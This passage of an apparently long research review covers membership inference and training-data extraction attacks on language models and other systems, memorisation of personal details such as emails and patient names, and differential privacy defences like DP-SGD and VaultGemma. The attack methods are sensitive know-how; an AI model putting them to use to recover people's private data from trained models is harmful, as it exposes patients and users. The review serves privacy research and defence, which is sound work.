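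The experiment used five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These are open models whose training data is published. Four blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505, so the groups had no obvious differences. Six published attacks scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none did significantly better than guessing at any model size.

In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models and later stages of training, using OLMo 2, another open model family. They matched members to non-members by wording and, where possible, by date and quality, and discarded any non-member that overlapped substantially with the training data. Of 18 attacks, the best that needed no labelled examples was one of the simplest, comparing how well the model predicts a text with how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink it. The table shows its AUC.

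| Parameters | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 7 billion | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 13 billion | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 32 billion | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Mid-training uses smaller, more carefully chosen collections, and post-training teaches the model to follow instructions. The higher scores at these stages came mainly from sets of maths problems written or selected for training. Under the more effective attacks, the maths sets averaged 0.86, against 0.59 for everything else. Repetition doesn't explain the gap, because one maths set appeared only 1.5 times on average in the training data and scored 0.74, while a collection of web pages appeared nine times and scored 0.62.

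The pretraining scores may be slightly too high because, for the web pages and computer code, the members came from just above the developer's quality cut-off and the non-members from just below it. The more effective attacks scored about 0.62 on these two sources, compared with 0.50 on academic papers and 0.57 on web pages about maths, which had no such cut-off. A word-counting classifier found no difference between members and non-members, but it had only about 150 texts from each group for these two sources and could have missed a subtle difference.

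Shi and colleagues also repeated the test without matching the two groups. On web pages about maths, this raised one attack's score by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31. A poorly designed test can therefore miss a real leak or indicate one that doesn't exist.

### A stronger attack on pretrained models

Neither benchmark shows whether pretrained models leak little or these low-compute attacks fail to detect the leaks. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by running LiRA in full. They trained more than 4,000 language models, each on up to 50 million web texts, and used 128 shadow models per attack. Training followed common practice, with one pass through the data and about 20 word fragments per parameter.

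| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA clearly beat guessing, so pretrained models do leak some membership information, and attacks that use less computing power miss part of it. But the leak was small, even for an observer with far more computing power than most real observers have. For the 140-million-parameter model, LiRA scored about 14 million texts, half of which were in the training data. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, only 713 were members, so about 29% of the attack's strongest predictions were wrong. The model was very unlikely to reproduce any of the 713 word for word.

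The results for individual texts were also unstable. Whether LiRA identified a given member often depended on the random order of the training data. Texts that the model saw late in training were easier to detect, as were longer ones.

The table shows no steady trend with model size, perhaps because the larger models also had more training data. When Hayes and colleagues gave every model the same 8.3 million texts, larger models leaked more.

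Repeating the training data made a bigger difference. A 44-million-parameter model scored 0.620 after one pass through its data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data, though the total amount of training was the same. The 140-million-parameter model's score rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, often with several passes over the same records, so those records tend to be easier to detect. A hospital or bank is most likely to use its own records this way, so the data also tend to be more private.

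*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) presents an attack that compares a fine-tuned model with the original. The attack focuses on words that the fine-tuned model fails to predict, because both models usually predict the other words well. It runs each model once on the text and needs no shadow models. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on news articles, it identified 46.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 15.8% for earlier work. At the same false-positive rate, no attack in Wang and colleagues' test of pretrained models identified more than 2.5%.

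Hiding the model's word probabilities would block this attack but not all others. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses only the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. The method turns each record into four questions about its details and counts the record as training data if the model gets at least two right. The average AUC was 0.873 across six fine-tuned models and four data sets, and 0.815 for invented medical records.

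A model guessing at random among four options would get at least two of four questions right 26% of the time, so four questions are too few to establish with much certainty whether one person's record was in the training data. More questions would help if the record contains enough details that the model could not have learned elsewhere.

Some of the highest scores for fine-tuned models have the same weakness as the early tests of pretrained ones. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) used full access to three models to adjust each model's parameters slightly, making it worse at one record, and measured how its internal activity changed. The AUC ranged from 0.90 to almost 1.00. But the members were questions with correct answers, while the non-members were either facts from after the model's pretraining or questions with wrong answers. A model can distinguish correct answers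 from wrong ones without having trained on those questions, so part of the score may reflect general knowledge.

### Skill charts on learning platforms

Systems sometimes display information that makes it easier to detect whether a record was in the training data. Many learning platforms show each student a chart of their skills, with one spoke per skill and a longer spoke for greater mastery. The model estimates these skill levels from the student's answers and uses them to predict future answers. *P-MIA* tests whether the chart helps an observer tell which answers the model was trained on.

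The observer first converts the chart back into numbers, using an edge-detection program to find the corners of the shape and measure their distances from the centre. The program's average error was between 0.01 and 0.03, so showing the skill levels only as a picture hid almost nothing. The observer then gives a classifier the skill levels, the student's actual answer to a question and the model's prediction of that answer.

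The researchers used two high-school maths exams, taken by 4,209 and 3,911 students, and a fractions test taken by 536. The table compares this attack, on two of the models they tested, with a black-box attack that had access only to the answer and the prediction.

| Data | Model | AUC without the chart | AUC with the chart | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First maths exam | NeuralCD | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
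| | KSCD | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Second maths exam | NeuralCD | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| | KSCD | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Fractions test | NeuralCD | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| | KSCD | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.22 |

These near-perfect scores may overstate how well the attack would work on a real platform. The models learn a student's skill levels by training on that student's answers, so a student left out of training would have an easily recognised, meaningless chart. If the non-members included such students, the attack would do worse on a real platform, which has little reason to show anyone a meaningless chart. The observer also needs examples from the same platform that they already know to be members and non-members.

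An outsider who can see the chart already knows that the student uses the platform, so learning that the student's record was in the training data may reveal little more that is sensitive. The attack seems more useful for checking whether a company has removed a student's data from a model. In most cases, it still worked well after each of three quick methods meant to make a model "forget" chosen records without full retraining. After one of these methods, its AUC for NeuralCD on the second maths exam was still 0.99. Retraining the model without the records protected them.

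### Recommender systems

For recommenders, the usual question is whether any of a person's history was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the observer knows what a person has bought or rated and can see the list recommended to them. The attack represents each item as a vector, then compares the average vector of the person's past choices with that of the recommended items. If the two averages are close, the system has probably learned the person's tastes. A shadow recommender provides examples of how close the averages usually are for members and for non-members.

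The attack's AUC reached 0.987 on Amazon music data when the observer knew which recommendation method the system used. On data from the music service Last.fm, the AUC fell from 0.929 to 0.827 when the observer's shadow recommender used a different method from the real one.

The system in these tests recommended the most popular items to all non-members, so the attack only had to distinguish personalised recommendations from a list of popular items. When Zhang and colleagues had the system choose randomly from a larger set of popular items for non-members, the attack's performance fell by 12% to 41%, depending on the recommendation method. A better test would compare people whose histories were used to train the model with people who receive personalised recommendations from a model that was not trained on their histories.

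Newer recommenders built on language models can read a user's history from the prompt, the text supplied with each request. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) therefore distinguishes membership in the training data from membership in the prompt. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, He, Fang and colleagues (2025) designed two attacks on histories that the operator places in the prompt as examples, and concluded from tests on three data sets that the threat is realistic. Taking a person's history out of the prompt would remove this leak, whereas retraining the model would not.

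## When models memorise and repeat sensitive details

Membership inference confirms that the training data included a record the observer already holds. In training data extraction, the model outputs something the observer did not know, such as a stranger's phone number. The model must first have memorised the number, meaning that its parameters retain information specific to that record, beyond general patterns. An assistant can also repeat facts from its stored memory of a user. The user can delete those facts, but a memorised detail remains until the developer changes the model.

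### Measuring how well a model has memorised a secret

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a test that researchers still use. The tester invents a random secret, called a canary, adds it to the training data and trains the model. They then rank all possible secrets of the same form by how probable the model makes them. The canary's exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

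There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9.

| Rank of the true number | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high without memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 bits | One in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 bits | One in a million |
| 500 million | 1 bit | One in two |

An observer who guesses numbers in the order the model ranks them will find a secret ranked 1,000th on the thousandth guess. Without the model, they would need about 500 million guesses on average. The maximum exposure depends on how many secrets are possible, so a four-digit PIN's exposure cannot exceed 13.3 bits, however well the model has memorised it.

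A model may not readily produce a secret even when the secret's exposure is at its maximum. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, the canary ranked first among the billion candidates and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up. But the model's most probable first digit was wrong, so choosing the most probable digit at each step would have produced a different number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore measures separately whether the model outputs the secret. In another test, Carlini and colleagues planted a social security number, and the model completed it once they supplied the first two to four digits.

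### Why a model retains some details

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make each passage in the data more probable. For ordinary text, most of that increase comes from learning general patterns such as grammar. These patterns don't help predict a stranger's phone number, which can become more probable only if the parameters store something about that number.

Models memorise a detail more strongly when it is repeated in the training data. Carlini and colleagues planted a made-up secret, called a canary, in the training text and measured its exposure, which is how strongly the model had memorised it. Exposure jumped each time training reached the canary, then faded as training moved on to other text. A detail that appears on many pages comes up more often in training, so its exposure has less time to fade between repeats.

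The size of the dataset matters too. In Smart Compose, Google's email-completion model, a canary that appeared once in about a billion training sequences had negligible exposure, and 10,000 copies raised it only to 10 bits. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, a single copy gave a canary about the same exposure, and four copies were enough for it to rank first. Both the 10,000 copies and the single copy made up roughly one in 100,000 sequences. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that small private datasets are risky partly because each record is a larger share of the data.

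Models can memorise details without overfitting. In one test, exposure, a measure of memorisation, peaked when the model predicted new text best. Stopping training before overfitting begins, a common precaution, therefore doesn't prevent memorisation.

Larger models memorise more. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile, a public collection of training text. They gave Pythia models up to 80 tokens (word fragments) of the text before each detail. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7% of the details exactly, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, reproduced 13.6%.

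### Recall or a good guess

A correct detail in a model's output can have three explanations. The model may have been given the preceding text from a training passage and continued it word for word. It may have linked the detail to a person's name, so that the name alone retrieves it. Or it may have guessed correctly from general patterns. A model that gives Anna Kowalski's address as anna.kowalski@gmail.com may have combined her name with a common format, which is a form of imputation.

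Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tried to separate these explanations in 32 languages, using three models with known training data. When prompted with the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest, a 13-billion-parameter model, reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. When prompted with only the person's name or another of their details, it reproduced 0.06% of email addresses and under 0.01% of phone numbers.

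Most of these successes look like guesses based on the supplied text. In the word-for-word test, on average, 90% of each recovered email address already appeared in that text, compared with 50% for the addresses the model missed. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a nearly identical fax number. When Luo and colleagues counted only email addresses that overlapped with the supplied text by less than half, the success rate was close to zero. The model could also reconstruct addresses that were not in its training data when the clues were strong.

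This method may be too strict, because a model can memorise an address that also happens to resemble its owner's name. A fairer test compares details from the training data with similar details from outside it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) does this with Wikipedia passages. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of passages from its training data. The false-positive rate, calculated from passages written after training ended, was 1.8%, so the model could have predicted about 24% of the apparent extractions without memorising them. For 50 tokens, the extraction rate was 0.74% and the false-positive rate was 0.04%.

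Most personal details are closer to ten tokens long than to 50, so studies that don't account for correct guesses probably overstate memorisation. The overstatement is worse for email addresses than for phone numbers, whose digits are harder to guess.

The same comparison can also detect memorisation that no observer could exploit. Llama 3.1 70B gave passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any comparable passage in a later book by the same author, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some memorised passages are so improbable that generating them would take longer than the age of the universe.

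### Details recovered from pretrained models

Research from 2021 to 2023 showed that real training data can be extracted from language models. According to *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026), researchers recovered hundreds of exact passages from GPT-2 by generating many texts and filtering them for signs of memorisation. Later studies found that more text could be extracted when the model was larger, when the passage was repeated in the training data, and when the model was prompted with a longer excerpt of the original. They also showed that closed commercial models were vulnerable.

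Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested newer models on 4,695 email addresses, 3,000 phone numbers and 9,005 Twitter handles from web pages in the Pile. They gave each model the 200 tokens before each detail, first in the original English and then in translation. The table shows the share of details that three of the seven models reproduced exactly.

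| Model | Emails, English | Emails, French | Phones, English | Phones, French | Handles, English | Handles, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 15.5% | 2.6% | 16.5% | 0.6% | 11.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 4.2% | 12.9% | 3.7% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.0% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 1.8% | 6.6% | 5.3% |

Nazare and colleagues conclude that models can repeat details in a different language from the one in which they memorised them, because models trained on many languages represent a passage and its translation in similar ways. Guessing could also explain much of this transfer. A faithful translation keeps the names in a passage, so a handle that resembles its owner's name is as easy to guess from a French translation as from the original. The study has no comparison group of details from outside the training data to show how much of the transfer is guessing.

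The phone numbers are better evidence of recall. GPT-J's success rate fell from 16.5% on the English passages to 0.6% on the French translations, although it still wrote a phone number for about half of the French passages. If it had merely been copying digits from a similar fax number in the passage, it should have done nearly as well in French, because translation leaves the fax number unchanged. Most of its English successes therefore probably depended on the exact wording of a memorised page.

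Subramani and colleagues found a different pattern, with their largest model reproducing 42 of 214 email addresses but only 6 of 142 phone numbers. They gave the model less of the text preceding each detail and tested far fewer phone numbers than the other study, so the two studies don't give a reliable general rate at which models reproduce phone numbers.

In all these tests, the observer already had the text surrounding the detail, and often the page containing it. Extraction is more worrying when the observer starts with nothing. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes 5,000 requests to GPT-J that named nobody. The replies contained an average of 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails, a public archive of a bankrupt energy company's correspondence that was in the model's training data. The researchers checked each address against the archive because models readily write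 plausible addresses that don't exist. A few matches could still be coincidences, produced by combining common names with the company's usual address format.

### Details recovered after fine-tuning on medical records

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to diagnose patients. They trained it on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, with the identifying details left in. They then measured how often the model repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens from a training record.

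| Text supplied | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 200 tokens | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% |

The increase is clear evidence of memorisation, though some of the repeated text will be standard hospital phrasing that reveals nothing about a patient. Across 10,000 responses, the fine-tuned model also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. This count is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues report no matching count for the model before fine-tuning. Ages are also fairly easy to guess, and some of the names may belong to doctors.

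In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for names. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to write follow-up plans, using discharge summaries from a Munich hospital drawn from a collection of 26,306. The names appeared only in the input text, not in the plans the model was trained to write. The researchers then gave the model the 50 tokens before a name and recorded its output.

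| What counted as a match | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The correct name | 1 | 1 |
| The correct name, with its first letter supplied | 25 (15 different names) | 91 (15 different names) |
| Any name in the dataset | 1,940 (719 different names) | 1,604 (1,334 different names) |

Fine-tuning made the model repeat some names more often, but it did not increase the number of different names it placed correctly. The last row shows that a raw count can be misleading, since the model produced 1,940 matches before it had trained on any hospital records, presumably because many patients and doctors have common German names. Larger models placed more names correctly, but not always because of fine-tuning. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the number of correct names fell from 51 to 40 after fine-tuning.

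The frequency of a name in the records explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers, which were among the most frequent, became extractable only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. The researchers suggest that a model is more likely to memorise a name if the surrounding text helps it do its task. Although repetition increases the risk, it is therefore a poor guide to which patients are exposed.

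The two medical studies don't conflict, because they used different models, tasks and measures. Together they show that a fine-tuned model can repeat long stretches of a patient's notes to someone who already has part of them. They provide much less evidence that an outsider could obtain a patient's name.

Further training doesn't reliably erase what a model has memorised. Li and colleagues took a model trained on medical texts and fine-tuned it again on exam questions. With 500 tokens of context, up to 87% of the memorised passages were the same before and after this fine-tuning.

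### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation by compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode that text with the model's help. They compared the model with a reference model that captures only general patterns, and counted any further saving as unintended memorisation:

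unintended memorisation = bits needed with the reference − bits needed with both models.

To find the most a model can memorise, researchers trained small models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits from a similar experiment with random labels.

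At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. If its training data contained 15 trillion tokens, that would be about 0.002 bits per token, so it could have memorised at most a tiny fraction of the data. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, unintended memorisation fell once the data exceeded the model's capacity, because learning general patterns then reduced errors more than storing individual passages did. They predict that membership inference will fail for the average text in most modern language models.

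Even so, a nine-digit number takes only about 30 bits, so the same capacity could in principle hold almost a billion such numbers. The model could use very little of that capacity for personal details and still expose many people.

### Whether accuracy requires memorisation

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that a model sometimes has to memorise the labels of some training examples to be accurate, so preventing memorisation can reduce accuracy. A model memorises an example's label, such as the diagnosis attached to a scan, if it gives that label after training on the example but probably would not have given it without that example.

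The argument starts from the observation that many kinds of data have a "long tail" of rare cases. Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on 100,000 records, and 5,000 rare forms of disease appear exactly once each. If each form affects one patient in 200,000 on average, together they account for 2.5% of future patients. A model that ignores the single examples will probably misdiagnose these patients:

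extra error ≈ number of single examples ignored × average frequency of each form.

The hospital can't solve this by having the model memorise only the useful examples. The review *SoK* (2023) explains that during training, a mislabelled record looks the same as the only example of a rare but real condition. The model has to fit both to get the rare condition right.

The conclusion assumes that rare cases make up a substantial share of future data and that common cases reveal little about them. It also assumes that most labels are correct, since memorising errors makes a model worse, and that the developer wants nearly the best possible accuracy. A developer who accepts a few more mistakes on rare cases can avoid some memorisation.

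Experiments with image classifiers support the theory, as does *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), which tested it on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends it, arguing that models can combine memorised rare features to handle new cases. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

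The theory also may not explain much of what today's language models memorise. It concerns labels, such as a patient's diagnosis, which may help with the next patient in a way that a phone number cannot. Models memorised Carlini and colleagues' canaries even though these were random and so useless for any prediction task. When the researchers trained two models to nearly the same accuracy with different settings, one memorised a canary far more strongly than the other, so at least some memorisation can be avoided without losing accuracy.

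*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) lists several studies that link memorisation in language models to worse performance on new problems, especially in logic, mathematics and coding. Morris and colleagues' finding that memorisation declines as models learn general patterns is consistent with those studies. Feldman's argument about rare cases does not justify retaining names and phone numbers, but these findings do not refute it, so a hospital that limits memorisation should check whether its model has become worse at diagnosing rare diseases.

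### Removing duplicates and names

Repetition encourages memorisation, so developers often delete repeated passages before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that this reduced memorised output about tenfold. But in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), deduplication reduced memorisation only slightly, perhaps because the models trained on the cleaned data one and a half times, which reintroduced some repetition.

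Deduplication also misses copies that are not quite identical. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that it reduced memorisation of passages repeated up to about 100 times but not of those repeated more often, probably because some near-copies remained. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) showed that such copies still reinforce each other. In a test with ten planted copies of a passage, with four tokens replaced in the altered ones, a membership attack on the original passage scored an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.90 when all the copies were identical. A model can memorise a person's address in the same way if many websites present it slightly differently.

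Models memorise some passages that have no duplicates in the training data. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) measures how much better models predict a text when they have trained on it. Deduplication mostly did not affect the texts with the highest scores.

Software can remove names and other identifiers, but it misses some. When Li and colleagues manually reviewed 200 outputs that overlapped with patient records, they found 30 pieces of protected information that their detection tool had missed. They also found 98 sensitive details outside the standard definition of protected information, including histories of substance abuse, family circumstances and unusual treatments. Even without a name, a few such details could identify a patient to a relative or colleague. But removing them all would also remove much of the medical information the model is meant to learn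 from.

Removing one person's details can put others at risk. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that when they removed some people's details and retrained the model, it memorised details of other people it had not memorised before. Adding personal details had a larger effect, increasing the memorisation of others' details by up to 7.5 times. Data cleaning therefore can't guarantee each person a fixed level of protection, unlike training with carefully calibrated noise. A developer who deletes records on request and retrains the model needs to test again whether it has memorised the details of anyone still in the data, even if a filter blocks word-for-word copies in its output.

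## Differential privacy: what it guarantees and what it leaves open

Developers can't know in advance how much deleting names and duplicates will reduce memorisation. Differential privacy puts a proven limit on how much one person's data can change a system's outputs, and the limit holds whatever else an observer knows. Developers achieve this by adding random noise, which usually reduces accuracy. The guarantee covers only the data and outputs that the developer chose to protect, so a system can satisfy differential privacy and still reveal private traits.

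### The definition

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes a medical database that answers only questions about large groups. An observer asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Subtracting one answer from the other reveals whether X has the trait. If the database adds random noise to each answer, the difference no longer shows this for certain. An average error of about one person per answer gives fairly strong protection and hardly affects a count of 5,000.

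Differential privacy specifies how much noise is enough. Let D be a dataset, D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed, and M a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a noisy count or the training of a model. In the version that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) use in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

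Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The number ε is called the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger protection. At ε = 0.1 the largest factor is 1.1, at ε = 1 it is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is 2,981.

Abadi and colleagues recommend a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records. With δ at or above that fraction, a procedure could publish one randomly chosen record in full and still satisfy the definition.

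If a system releases t outputs, each with a budget of ε, the whole series has a budget of at most tε. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) states this rule and also that no later calculation on a private output can weaken its guarantee. Similarly, if one person contributed k records, the limit on the combined effect of those records is kε, with a larger δ.

### Private training, step by step

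Ordinary training takes a batch of records, uses a calculation called the gradient to work out how each parameter should change to predict them better, and repeats this many thousands of times. Abadi and colleagues' method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), changes the procedure as follows.

1. The program forms a batch by picking each record at random with a small fixed probability, such as 1%.
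2. It calculates a separate gradient for every record in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking any that is longer than a limit C until its length is C. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the total, and divides by the batch size.
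5. It adjusts the parameters using this noisy average and updates a running total of the privacy budget spent.

Without clipping, an unusual record could have a gradient of any size, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. With the clipping bound C and the noise level σ both equal to 1, a single record can move the total by at most 1, about as much as the noise does. If the gradients of 10,000 records in a batch point the same way, they can move it by up to 10,000. The model can therefore learn patterns shared by many records despite the noise, which hides most details found in only one. This is also why private training needs large batches.

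The last step, accounting, calculates a total ε for the whole run. Adding up the budgets of thousands of steps would give a huge number. Abadi and colleagues found a tighter calculation that uses the shape of the noise and the fact that any given record is absent from most batches. For a run of 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the best earlier method gave ε = 9.34 and theirs gave 1.26. Both values apply to the same trained model, because the new method improves only the proof.

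### The limit on membership attacks

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of outputs that would make an observer answer "member" for a particular record. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability of an output in S when the record was in the training data, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the same probability when it was not. These are the two probabilities in the definition, so

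TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

The argument makes no assumption about how the observer chose S. It therefore covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and observers who have the model's parameters and every other training record. Applying the definition to the outputs outside S gives a second limit, which matters when the first exceeds 100%:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ.

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that, conversely, a procedure that keeps every possible test within these limits is differentially private. The table gives the highest true-positive rate that the two limits allow when δ is negligible.

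| ε | At a 1% false-positive rate | At a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 14.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, an observer who starts with even odds that someone's record was used can become at most 73% sure. At ε = 8, they could become 99.97% sure, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. *Advancing privacy in learning analytics using differential privacy* (Liu, Shakya and colleagues, 2025) reports that values up to 1 are commonly considered strong, and values between 1 and 10 a reasonable balance between privacy and usefulness. Values in the upper half of that range may protect privacy well in practice, but the proof accounts for little of that protection.

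Jebreel and colleagues proposed that a convincing attack should have a true-positive rate 171 times its false-positive rate. Under the differential privacy limit, no attack can reach that ratio if ε is below about 5.1 and δ is negligible.

*That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) proves that advantage is also limited, to at most about 1 − e^−ε, which is 0.63 at ε = 1. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a tighter limit, which holds even when the attacker chooses the records. Combining the two inequalities above gives a maximum of 0.46 at ε = 1, with a true-positive rate of 73% and a false-positive rate of 27%.

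### Why attacks find less than the limit allows

Erlingsson and colleagues trained simple classifiers on shopping records with different amounts of noise, then attacked the classifiers. For a model with ε = 10 under modern accounting, the attack identified 7.8% of members of the training set at a 5% false-positive rate, while the guarantee would have permitted almost 100%.

The proof must cover the worst possible dataset and an observer who sees every noisy update during training, whereas a real observer usually sees only the finished model, trained on ordinary records. The accounting may also overstate ε. Under the simplest accounting method, the same shopping model would have ε = 8,421. However, the attack was basic and compared each record's loss with an average, so a better attack might have found more.

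An audit tries to narrow this gap from below. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how auditors fix a pair of datasets, which they may design to be especially revealing, and estimate how often each leads to a given result. For a model, an auditor can plant an unusual record, train many copies with it and many without it, and try to tell the two groups apart. Rearranging the limit on membership attacks gives

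ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The shopping model's true ε was therefore probably at least ln(7.8/5), or about 0.44. Erlingsson and colleagues report a lower figure, 0.04, because they worked from the attack's advantage instead of the ratio. Either way, the true value could be anywhere from less than 1 up to 10.

The number of trials limits what an audit can show. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the planted record and 1,000 without it, and tells them apart perfectly. The false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so the audit can establish only that ε is at least about 5.8. A low result may mean that the model leaks little or that the auditor's attack was weak. An estimate reliably above the developer's stated ε is more decisive, because it means there is a mistake in the proof or the software. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*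 presents an open-source library with tools for clipping, noise, accounting and auditing.

### VaultGemma and the cost of private pretraining

VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model that Google pretrained entirely with differential privacy and released in September 2025. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), ε is at most 2 and δ is about one in nine billion. The unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

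Google trained the model on 2,048 specialised chips, making 100,000 updates that each averaged the gradients of about 518,000 sequences. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens, a very large number for its size. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that for a fixed amount of computing, private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than developers normally choose.

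The table compares the percentage of questions that three models answered correctly: VaultGemma; Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy; and GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
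| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. VaultGemma used the older design and training methods of Gemma 2, so private training explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3.

To test for memorisation, Google gave VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages. VaultGemma never produced the next 50 tokens, even approximately, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some passages.

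VaultGemma appears to have no successor yet. Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page lists no announcement of one up to October 2026, and researchers were still using VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining that autumn. One such study, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), had models write encyclopaedia articles and automatically checked their claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles did not exist when OpenAI trained it. A model that has not learned a fact tends to state something false instead, which is a serious problem if a hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes.

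### The cost of private fine-tuning

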